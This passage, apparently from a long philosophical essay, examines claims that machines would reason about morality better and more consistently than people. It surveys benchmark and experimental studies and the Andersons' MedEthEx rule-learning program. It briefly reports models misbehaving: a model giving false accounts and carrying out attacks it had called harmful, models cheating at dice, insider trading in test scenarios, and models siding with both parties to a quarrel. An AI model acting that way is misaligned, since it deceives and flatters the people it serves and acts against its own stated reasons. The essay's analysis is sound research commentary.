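Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow under the benchmark's own rules, which require a criterion to reflect what most good answers would include. When they had models rewrite those criteria, the average score for the original essays rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the criteria probably were unfair, but Chiu and colleagues had also asked for criteria "specific to the context of the moral dilemma", and noticing what is special about a case may be a large part of moral expertise. After the rewriting, a model small enough to run on a laptop scored 89.0% and the best model scored 91.8%. A test that barely separates those two is unlikely to show whether either reasons better than a person.

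### Comparing the answers directly

Kilov and colleagues had ordinary people judge pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. In their first experiment, six models and members of the public analysed 12 dilemmas from published collections. The 590 judges compared the answers on five criteria, including spotting what mattered and drawing a clear conclusion. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any criterion, and GPT-4o did better on four. But the margins were small. GPT-4o's largest advantage implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

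The second experiment used 12 new cases with the morally important facts buried among irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at picking out the important facts. Those models are old, and Lazar reports that newer ones can pick out the important facts despite this kind of distraction in a set of 1,000 cases. He now thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person.

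More awkwardly, professional philosophers did no better than the public at any of the five tasks. Training in philosophy may not help with such cases, or it may help in ways the judges couldn't recognise. If the judges couldn't recognise expert reasoning, their verdicts on the models are not worth much either. Showing that a machine reasons better than people requires judges who can recognise better reasoning.

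In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues set out three more general problems with the evidence, which co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained to UAB Reporter (2026). The first is that a good answer may only imitate text the model was trained on, which includes the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. Haas and colleagues propose testing models on cases that nobody has written about, such as an unusual arrangement for artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar text might mistake this for incest.

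The second is that moral considerations interact. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary many such details and check whether the model's answer changed only when it should. The third is that moral standards differ between cultures and professions, so a model might do well by one community's standards and badly by another's.

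How much these problems matter depends on what the machine is for. Imitation is a serious objection to a machine that people want for situations nobody foresaw, but not to one that applies agreed norms in familiar situations, where a remembered answer is as good as a new one. The existence of several standards also makes it unclear what "better" means. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models and found that 75% compared the models' judgements with some reference answer, usually one that people had supplied. A test against people's answers cannot show that a machine judges better than they do, because it counts every disagreement with them as a mistake. Only 15% of the evaluations assessed whether a judgement was reasonable.

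None of this evidence supports Gips's saint, because it concerns what models write about a dilemma rather than how they act. Snoswell and colleagues say that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. The experiments on cheating at dice and the fake accounts of Claude Mythos 5 also suggest this. Gips assumed that a robot would not have the human weakness of knowing what is right and doing something else, but language models turn out to have a version of it.

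### Whether moral judgement needs emotion

Advocates count machines' lack of emotion as an advantage. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that some philosophers and psychologists consider emotions a necessary part of moral judgement. If emotions are necessary, a machine without them could not make moral judgements at all, let alone better ones than people make.

Formosa and Ryan answer that humans may need emotions to make good decisions, but other kinds of agents may not. Emotions give people quick hints and motivate them to act, but also mislead them, and a machine might get the benefits in another way. Their example is Arkin's work on guilt, in which a robot has a variable that rises when a strike does more damage than the governor predicted. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. The robot feels nothing, but the variable makes it more careful after a mistake,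 which is one of the things guilt does for people.

This is a good answer if emotion matters only for its effects. It does not satisfy sentimentalists, who think that moral judgements are feelings or depend on them. On a strict version of that view, a machine without feelings can produce sentences about right and wrong but cannot make a moral judgement. Lazar asks whether a competent machine without feelings would instead be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He adds that it might support the theory if models' moral judgements turned out to depend on internal mechanisms that work like emotions.

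The machine's effects matter more in practice than the definition of judgement. A triage program that reliably sent the sickest patients in first would save lives even if people refused to call its output a moral judgement. It is less clear whether designers can find substitutes for all the useful effects of emotion. Guilt after excessive damage is easy to imitate because the robot can measure the damage. But sympathy for a man in an undignified position stopped Orwell, and no designer would have thought to list that. Anger made the troops in Iraq more dangerous to civilians, and replacing soldiers with machines that lack anger might also remove the sympathy.

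### Losing the skill

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if machines did reason about morality better than people, it might make sense to hand our moral decisions over to them, but only if moral reasoning is not itself part of a good human life. Aristotle thought it was, and that people acquire moral understanding through practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues on similar grounds that machines could cause moral deskilling. Nurses learn when to be firm and when to give way by looking after difficult patients, and if robots do this work, new nurses may never learn.

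Formosa and Ryan agree that this is a reason for caution, especially in care work. But they think it would be "morally perverse" to reject better decision-makers just so that people could keep making worse decisions themselves. The practice people get from making decisions does not help a child killed by a bad one. Formosa and Ryan also expect people to keep plenty of opportunities for practice in their relationships, in choosing how to live, and even in novels and video games.

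Whether that kind of practice is enough depends on how well moral skill transfers between settings. Airline pilots keep up their skills in simulators, but the simulators closely copy the cockpit and regulators require pilots to use them. Nobody requires people to practise moral judgement, and being a good friend may not teach someone how to tell a stranger that her treatment has failed.

Few studies have measured moral deskilling directly, and the closest well-known evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall,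 and spotting a growth is a visual skill rather than a moral one. Still, it suggests that experienced professionals can lose a skill within months.

Losing moral skill would matter even to someone who cares only about good outcomes, because people need that skill to notice when a machine's moral reasoning has gone wrong and to decide whether its successor is better. Without it, they can no longer check the claim that machines reason better about morality, which was the reason for handing over the decisions. Lazar sees the same danger but thinks machines will need considerable moral competence of their own, to judge when to support a person's thinking and when to take over from it.

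### An adviser or an agent

Formosa and Ryan suggest that, when there is time, machines could advise people in their moral deliberations and leave the final decision to a person. The evidence supports this role much better than that of an AMA. Models are good at listing what matters in a written dilemma, which is what an adviser does. But someone has to write the dilemma down first, and Lazar remarks that this is most of the work of noticing what matters. Unlike an adviser, which can rely on its user for this, an AMA has to do it alone.

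Advice also avoids the weakest step of the argument, that whoever reasons better should decide. A wise friend may know better than you whom you should marry, but that gives the friend no right to choose for you. That step is more plausible when the decision affects other people and everyone agrees on the aim, as in an emergency ward, where patients have a strong interest in getting the best judge. It is least plausible for a machine with power over a whole society. Lazar would not want a superintelligent AI to govern by a demanding conception of moral truth, even if its makers sincerely believed in it. He would limit its power and require it to justify its actions in terms that the people subject to it could not reasonably reject, as liberals require of the state.

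A machine that only gives advice could still deskill its users, since someone who always follows the advice gets no more practice than someone who lets the machine decide. It would probably do less damage if it asked for the user's view before giving its own.

Even Arkin's evidence supports something short of an autonomous robot. His governor works by blocking shots, so engineers could put it between a human operator and the weapon. The weapon would then fire only if the operator chose to shoot and the governor allowed it. In the earlier example, soldiers wrongly shot four civilians in 1,000 encounters and the robot shot six. Giving the soldiers a governor could not raise their number above four unless they became careless because they expected it to catch their mistakes. The governor would sometimes block a lawful shot, which could get soldiers killed. But it would stop some of the shots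 that soldiers fire in anger, and an operator who felt sorry for a man holding up his trousers could still decide not to fire.

In the car crash that Formosa and Ryan describe, there is no time for a person or an adviser to help. But the designers have plenty of time before they sell the car, and they could ask a machine for advice when they write the rule the car will follow.

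## The claim that machines would be morally consistent

Another attraction of a rule that designers write in advance is that every car will follow it in the same way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins report the broader claim that a robot would never tire, would not favour one person or group over another, and would make the same choice every time. People do badly by this standard. A nurse at the end of a double shift may give way to a patient she would have argued with that morning.

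"Consistent" can mean at least four things. Suppose a care robot lets a patient refuse her pill. The robot is repeatable if it would make the same decision whenever exactly the same case came up. It is stable if it would still make that decision when only irrelevant details changed, such as the colour of her dressing gown. It is coherent if the principle behind the decision does not contradict the other principles it acts on. And its conduct matches its reasons if it does not hide the pill in her food after telling her that she has a right to refuse.

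A machine can have one of these properties without the others. A robot that let only patients in even-numbered rooms refuse would be perfectly repeatable, but it would not treat like cases alike.

### Removing contradictions from a principle

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson aim above all for coherence. In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they say their approach "does not permit inconsistency". They resolve any contradictions while the machine is learning the principle it acts on. Keeping a person in charge where ethicists disagree also excludes many of the cases most likely to produce contradictions.

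The resulting principle, according to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), is complete and consistent with respect to its training cases, meaning that it agrees with the ethicists' verdict on every one. The robot uses the principle to compare its possible actions two at a time and sort them from best to worst. This involves no chance, so the robot also ranks the actions the same way whenever the situation is the same.

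The machine's stated reasons also match its conduct, because the principle it cites to justify a choice is the one it used to make that choice. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the Andersons' program GenEth can also report how two options compared on each ethical feature.

However, the guarantee of coherence covers only the training cases. Suppose a principle ranks one action above another if the first is at least one degree better at preventing harm, or at least two degrees better at respecting autonomy. Both clauses might fit every case the ethicists supplied. But suppose the robot then has to choose between reminding a patient again and leaving her alone, where reminding her is one degree better on harm but two degrees worse on autonomy. The harm clause ranks reminding her higher and the autonomy clause ranks leaving her alone higher, so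 the principle ranks each action above the other. The Andersons' principles can set minimum scores on several duties at once, which makes such clashes less likely but does not rule them out.

Erica Neely doubts that anyone can resolve every contradiction. She says that every ethical theory has limits, and that ethicists would have stopped arguing about which theory to follow if one were settled. Her point that we trust people who are not perfectly consistent also applies here, but it weakens the advocates' case. If machines only have to be as consistent as a trustworthy person, consistency is no longer a reason to prefer a machine to that person.

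### Asking a language model the same question again

A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how much this randomness affects moral verdicts. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. They submitted each post three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. People may well be less consistent than this if they judged the same post three times without remembering their earlier answers.

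Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but not always completely consistent. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran seven models 300 times at each of several temperatures on a scenario that tempts a model into insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 53.3% of runs at a temperature of 0.6 and still did so in 5.3% at zero. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. Models can evidently be very consistent on some questions, perhaps because their training firmly settled the answers.

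### Details that should not matter

In some psychology experiments, people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested GPT-4.1 and three small models for the same weakness. Before each moral question, they put a short passage about something pleasant, dull or unpleasant, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They left out anything as serious as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from a duty.

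In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the largest effect was on Llama 3.2. An unpleasant passage lowered the probability that it would choose the moral action by almost 30 percentage points on average. Dull passages caused most of the same drop, so the unpleasantness accounts for only part of it. In these cases, no model's probability was more than about 9 points lower after an unpleasant passage than after a dull one.

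Emotional tone mattered much more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. With an unpleasant passage, the probability that Gemma 3 would call an action wrong rose by 48 percentage points, and it was 53 points higher than with a dull passage.

GPT-4.1 was less sensitive than the small models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference. In one case, Qwen3 took a passage about an untidy roommate as a sign that the user might be in a bad mood and so might act worse.

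Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar problem in larger models. Trivial edits to a post, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as change when the question is just repeated. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3%. Both versions described the same conflict, though a judge might reasonably be more suspicious of someone telling their own story. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Models designed to reason at length were not much more consistent. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can affect a model's judgments.

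Libert and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had them act instead of judge. In one scenario, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In a third, a customer of a financial company asks what it does with personal data, and the agent is supposed to send a link instead of answering. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings at five levels of seriousness and ran every combination 100 times.

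At one level of seriousness, rewording a scenario changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action in question by 99 percentage points. The largest gap for GPT-5.4 was 97 points, and only Mistral Large's gaps all stayed below 50. Typical gaps were smaller, but the largest ones matter because a patient's case could be worded in a way that produces one.

Libert and colleagues also say that in the data scenario most models gave opposite answers to the same prompt about half the time. Their score does not quite establish this because it pools answers across the five wordings. A model that always disclosed the information under three wordings and never under the other two would score about the same as one that answered at random, even though it always gave the same answer to the same wording.

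Newer models were not clearly better. Llama 3.3, from 2024, averaged 0.68 on an overall score from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.53. This score also covers how sensibly a model responds as the stakes rise. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that three scenarios are too few to rank models. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

The evidence also counts against the hope that machines would be impartial. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, the characteristics covered by discrimination law. Every model showed significant biases, but the groups they favoured varied by model and dilemma. A model can repeat the same bias every time, which makes it worse for the people it disadvantages.

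### Contradictory advice

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models endorsed inaction more often than people did. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes the comparison of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. A preference for inaction can be consistent. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who always decided that way would be coherent.

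In the second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that the models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, while the people did not. This is harder to defend. If a user asked such a model whether to report a colleague, it might answer no, and it might also answer no if she asked instead whether to keep quiet.

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a test of a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on advice posts told from both perspectives. In about 45% of cases, the model sided with the narrator both times, so two people who had quarrelled could each be told they were right.

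Zhu and Lazar think sceptics have made too much of results like Shaw and Cheung's. But their own evidence is about which considerations models can list, and a model could list the same ones every time and still weigh them differently.

### Whether the reasons match the choice

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, six well-known dilemmas. One was the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into six stages, from avoiding punishment at the bottom to following universal principles at the top. Other models then assigned each of more than 600 answers to a stage.

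They put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where only about 20% of human reasoning falls. The average stage barely changed across dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 to 5.61. Kasat and colleagues see this uniformity as a sign that the models had learned to sound morally mature and were not responding to each particular problem. They may be right, but a philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas, and an advocate of AMAs would call that consistency. Similar stage scores are also weak evidence of whether the verdicts are consistent with one another.

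Across all the models, reasons and choices broadly matched. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen3 reasoning model showed the smallest gaps. The measure is questionable because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. Someone at any stage can conclude that Heinz should or should not steal the drug. Claude Mythos 5 is a clearer case of mismatch, since it usually called an attack harmful when asked and carried it out anyway.

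### Consistent by what standard

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise a more basic objection. They argue that consistency is a public good only if people know the moral truths in advance, but advocates want AMAs for situations that nobody can foresee. They imagine a car that drives off a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car. People disagree about whether that would be right. If it is wrong, there is no benefit in having a fleet of cars that does it every time. The objection does not depend on moral realism, because a machine can also be consistently wrong by norms that people merely agree on.

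It is a little too strong, however, because even a poor rule has some advantages if a machine applies it the same way to everyone. People can predict what will happen to them and argue about the rule in public, and nobody sees a neighbour treated better for no reason. An ordinary published rule has these advantages too, so they give little reason to build a machine that reasons morally.

Judging consistency also requires a standard for which cases are alike. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test that changes the wording of a dilemma but not its physical consequences. Some versions add vivid suffering, such as "terrified screams", and others bring in relationships. A strict utilitarian might call a model inconsistent if it breaks a rule to help a sister but not to help a stranger, but most people think they owe their sisters more. *LLMs displaying less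 cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that removing biases from models requires somebody to decide which biases a model should have, since a preference for inaction, for example, is a bias to a utilitarian but a principle to someone else.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues came close to testing the objection directly. They trained the small Gemma model to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged best. After training, its verdict on ambiguous cases from a different test changed with the order of the options 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its judgement did not improve. It was as likely as before to side with the narrator, it accepted users' framing of a problem slightly more often, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Anyone who checked only its consistency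 would have concluded that the training had worked, though this is just one small model.

A firm principle can also keep a machine from adjusting when circumstances change. In the data scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was admirably decisive, disclosing the information almost every time. But it kept insisting on disclosure even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer said he would rather read the policy online.

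### One hundred people and one machine

Suppose 100 hospitals each have one person who makes 100 kinds of moral decisions. Each kind comes up once a year in every hospital, which makes 10,000 decisions a year. Each person gets 10% of the kinds wrong, independently of the others. Then all the hospitals replace these people with copies of one perfectly repeatable machine, which also gets 10% of the kinds wrong.

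| | 100 people | One machine in 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in a year | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hospitals that get a given kind of case wrong | Usually between 4 and 16 | None or all 100 |
| Chance that a second hospital would correct a mistake | 90% | 0% |
| Separate faults to correct | About 1,000 | 10 |

The average error is the same, but the errors are distributed very differently. When people decide, a patient who suspects a mistake can ask at another hospital and will probably get the right answer. Anyone comparing the hospitals' records would also see that most handled her kind of case differently. With the machine, every hospital repeats the mistake, so there is no dissenting judgement to help people notice it, and the agreement of 100 hospitals may even look like evidence that the decision was right.

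The last row shows the machine's advantage, which is that anyone who discovers one of its ten faults can correct it everywhere at once. If inspectors found and corrected five of them halfway through the year, they would prevent 250 wrong decisions. To prevent as many wrong decisions by people, they would have to correct about 500 separate faults, most of which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. So the machine is better if someone outside the system is looking for its mistakes, and worse if the hospitals rely on one another to notice them. The people checking the machine would need to keep their own moral skills in practice.

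Real people are less independent than this. Doctors who trained at the same schools share blind spots, and whole professions have shared prejudices for generations. Hospitals could also buy different machines. Any two of the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested agreed on only 63% to 77% of cases, so a second model could provide some of the disagreement that would be missing with only one.

A language model's lack of repeatability can be useful. Small changes to a story were most likely to alter a model's verdict in the cases where the verdict also varied from run to run. A hospital could ask the model about each case several times and send the case to a person whenever the answers differed. This would not catch cases the model gets wrong every time.

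Correcting a language model once is also harder than the example suggests. The training that made Gemma more consistent on moral dilemmas made it less consistent at comparing pairs of arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%. A developer who corrects one fault therefore has to check for new ones.

### Where the claim holds

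The claim is largely true of hand-built systems like the Andersons', at least in the domains their builders prepared them for. The same input always produces the same output, and the reasons these systems report are the ones that determined it. They are also stable, though in a rather trivial way, because the colour of a dressing gown cannot affect a robot that has no input for it. For the same reason, the robot cannot take account of anything important that its builders left out.

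The claim that machines would be morally consistent is mostly false of the language models that researchers have tested. These models don't tire, but they are still unstable and can contradict themselves in ways that would embarrass most people. A developer can make a model's answers more repeatable by lowering the sampling temperature, but this doesn't stop the model from responding to details that shouldn't matter.

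Neither kind of machine can guarantee that patients with similar cases get similar treatment, because the machine bases its decision on a description of the case. Suppose two equally ill patients refuse the same pill, and one nurse records the danger as moderate while another records it as serious. A perfectly consistent robot may call the doctor for one patient and accept the other's refusal.

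## Building moral machines to learn about human morality

A moral machine has to work to prevent harm, but its builders may learn as much about morality if it fails. James Gips hoped that programming ethics would teach people about "the knowledge and assumptions built into the ethical theories themselves", in a passage that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote. He also hoped it would teach them to behave better. Vincent Wiegel wanted AMAs both to increase trust and to improve our understanding of moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins attribute a similar claim about understanding moral reasoning to James Moor.

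These hopes concern different kinds of knowledge. People might learn how they actually make moral judgements, which is a question for psychology. They might learn what follows from a moral theory, or from judgements they already accept, which is closer to logic. Or they might learn how they ought to live. If a program perfectly predicted how jurors react to a defendant's looks, people could learn a lot about jurors from it, but they would not learn how jurors ought to judge.

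### What a programmer has to spell out

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that applies Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one that produces the most net pleasure. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be and how likely that is. JEREMY scores the pleasure from −2 to +2 and the likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two, and adds up the results.

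Whoever wrote JEREMY had to decide how much worse agony is than irritation. On the program's scale, it is only twice as bad. If all the effects are very likely, the mild pleasure of three people (3 × 0.8 = 2.4) outweighs the agony of one (2 × 0.8 = 1.6). Bentham's theory doesn't require this ratio, so it is the program's own assumption. But anyone who wants to correct it has to propose another ratio, while a philosopher writing an essay can leave the ratio unspecified.

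Cave and colleagues report Susan Leigh Anderson's argument that putting their theories into computable form forces philosophers to face the implications. They add that the machine would have to show how it reached its conclusions. This is a plausible benefit, though a programmer may only rediscover old problems. For example, a utilitarian machine that looked ten steps ahead, with ten options at each step, would have to compare ten billion sequences of actions. In 1861, John Stuart Mill was already answering the complaint that nobody has time for utilitarian calculations.

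### Four cases and a rule

The Andersons preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's approach to Bentham's theory, because Bentham's could permit killing one person to save five. Ross thought that people have several duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one. He relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a particular case. According to Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the possibility that computers could help solve this problem was a major reason the team's ethicist became interested in machine ethics.

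Their program MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and a health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. The dilemma involves three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. Each action gets a score from −2 to +2 for each of the first two duties. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the decision is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands it and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of influences such as pain or irrational fear. Otherwise, accepting scores +1.

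Harm and benefit each have three possible levels and autonomy has two, which makes 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The scores below are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| Training case | Try again | Accept | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
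| A man refuses medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| A man with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself he is healthy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| A man refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, probably because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

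For each case, MedEthEx subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's. It also receives the reverse of each case as an example of a mistaken preference. The learning algorithm then looks for conditions that cover all the correct preferences and none of the mistaken ones. It found four conditions, which are the rows of this table. One action is better than another if the differences between their scores satisfy any one row.

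| Condition | Difference in harm score | Difference in benefit score | Difference in autonomy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| 2 | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| 3 | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| 4 | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

The health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the decision.

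Suppose a woman with an infected cut refuses an antibiotic because a neighbour wrongly told her that it causes strokes. Without it she will probably be ill for some weeks, but her quality of life will be the same afterwards. Her doctor can try again to persuade her or accept her refusal. On avoiding harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order, the doctor scores trying again as +1, 0 and −1, and accepting as −1, 0 and +1. Trying again is therefore ahead by 2 on avoiding harm, level on benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy, which satisfies the third condition. Accepting has the opposite differences (−2, 0 and 2), which satisfy none of the four conditions, so the doctor should try again.

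The doctor has already made a difficult moral judgement by counting the illness as a harm. In the training case about the virus, the ethicists counted relief from symptoms as a benefit. If the doctor counted it that way here, the scores would match that case and the program would recommend accepting the patient's refusal. MedEthEx asks users questions to help them choose the scores, but ethicists also had to supply the knowledge behind those questions.

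### Whether the principle was new

Formosa and Ryan report the Andersons' claim that nobody had explicitly stated this principle before. The exact wording may have been new, but much of the content was familiar. Anderson and colleagues themselves explain the verdict on the religious patient by saying that health workers must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision. The team also drew on the intuitions of Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued in 1989 that the test of a patient's competence should be stricter when the choice is riskier.

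Under the principle, any harm justifies trying again, but a loss of benefit does so only if it is large. Anderson and colleagues say this supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But the four training cases do not show this, because a rule that treats harm and benefit as equally important also gives the right answer every time. For decisions that are not fully autonomous, this rule adds the differences in harm and benefit and calls for trying again if the total is at least 4. The total is 2 for the virus patient and 4 for both the cancer patient and the man with the growth, so the rule calls for trying again only with the last two.

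The two rules disagree about only one of the 18 cases, that of the woman with the infected cut. Her total is 2, so the rival rule would have the doctor accept her decision. MedEthEx gives the other answer because its algorithm prefers conditions that restrict as few duties as possible. Anderson and colleagues count that answer as correct, so their ethicist presumably agreed with it. If so, the evidence for Ross's view is the ethicist's judgement about a patient like her, and the program helped only by drawing attention to that judgement.

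The training cases do teach something less obvious. Many people would try to settle such conflicts by giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results, as Gips's formula does for people's well-being. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. The religious patient and the cancer patient then require

$$3a > 4h + 4b \quad \text{and} \quad 2h + 2b > 2a$$

The first inequality means that *h* + *b* is less than three quarters of *a*, and the second means that it is more than *a*, so no weights satisfy both. Someone who accepts these two verdicts and this scoring has to give up fixed weights, and that is hard to see without writing the numbers down. But the result depends on the scoring. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +10 instead of +2, fixed weights could reproduce the right answer in all 18 cases.

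In their part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons also credit their method with forcing ethicists to examine inconsistencies. Suppose ethicists would accept one patient's refusal but challenge another's, when both patients have the same scores and differ only in that the second has a young child. No rule based on the three duties can fit both verdicts. The ethicists must either add a duty that accounts for the child or withdraw one of the verdicts. This is probably the best argument for the method, though a careful colleague might have spotted the inconsistency too.

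The Andersons have since extended the approach. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, report that a machine can also use a principle learned this way to guide its own behaviour. Their program EthEl deals with patients who refuse their medicine, and AZoRobotics describes a small humanoid robot, Nao, that the Andersons programmed to weigh the risk of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy. GenEth, a more general tool, helps ethicists find the principles implicit in their judgements about a given domain.

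All three programs depend on cases where ethicists already agree. Cave and colleagues observe that such a system might raise people's conduct to the level of the existing expert consensus. That would be an achievement, but it would not correct the experts if their consensus was mistaken. If ethicists in 1950 had agreed that doctors should hide a cancer diagnosis from patients, a program trained on their verdicts would have learned a rule in favor of hiding it.

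Robert Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that building ethics into machines presupposes a flawed understanding of ethics. On his view, a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in the same situation. MedEthEx is built on the opposite assumption, since it gives the same answer to any two health workers who enter the same scores. That seems right for hospital policy, where a patient's care should not depend on which nurse is on duty, but it is less convincing when a son is deciding whether to argue with his dying father.

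### Whether moral theories describe how people judge

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason about morality, so programming a theory will not help anyone understand *human* morality. They cite research suggesting that emotion drives moral judgement, that irrelevant features of a situation affect it, and that evolution has shaped it. They acknowledge that all of this is disputed, but conclude that a machine that perfectly emulated human morality would have to combine these factors instead of relying on ethical theory alone.

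This is a good objection to the claim that a machine like JEREMY shows how people judge. It doesn't affect what programmers learn about Bentham's theory, which has the same implications whether or not anyone reasons that way. It also doesn't show that people ought to follow their emotions. The research also raises a problem for the Andersons that the critics do not press. If irrelevant factors distort moral judgement, they may distort the ethicists' verdicts on the training cases, and a rule that fits those verdicts will preserve the distortion.

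Formosa and Ryan reply that building computer models can teach us about psychology. This is true if the builder is trying to model people. A model in which a patient's daughter grows more irritable as she tires could make predictions for psychologists to test. But most machine ethicists want to leave out such features, because they hope to build something that behaves better than a tired person.

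Alan Winfield comes closer to answering the objection because his aim is to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "what I cannot create, I do not understand". He also uses his rescue robots to test a theory of how minds work, which holds that an agent runs an internal simulation to anticipate what it and others will do. One lesson he draws from the robots is that it is a mistake to think they can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans can.

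A working model shows that a mechanism is enough to produce some behaviour, but not that people use the same mechanism. Engineers learned a lot about lift from building aeroplanes, but much less about how a sparrow flaps its wings. A failure is even harder to interpret, because another design might have worked. Winfield admits that his experiments are very simple and far from explaining human morality.

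Formosa and Ryan also think that trying to build AMAs will help settle whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm, which many philosophers doubt. MedEthEx shows that a short rule can handle 18 cases in which someone has already scored the duties. This is little evidence about the rest of morality, where the hard part is often noticing which duties are involved.

### Asking how machines should treat us

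The Andersons argue that machine ethics might teach people how they ought to live. When people ask how they themselves should behave, they are tempted to protect their own position, but the Andersons expect them to take a fresher view when they ask how machines should treat them. The Andersons compare this to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in society. Someone who might turn out to be the neediest person has a reason to choose principles that look after the needy.

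The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who design or buy machines usually know who they are. In the research on self-driving cars that Aharoni and colleagues cite, people became self-interested again as soon as they imagined themselves as the passenger. Rawls's veil removes people's knowledge of who they are, and it would work equally well for a question about how people should behave.

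How a machine should treat us is also an easier question than how we should treat one another. A care robot needs no sleep and has no children, so it can give a patient all its time. Its designers never have to ask how much time a tired daughter may keep for herself, which is one of the main moral questions in looking after a parent.

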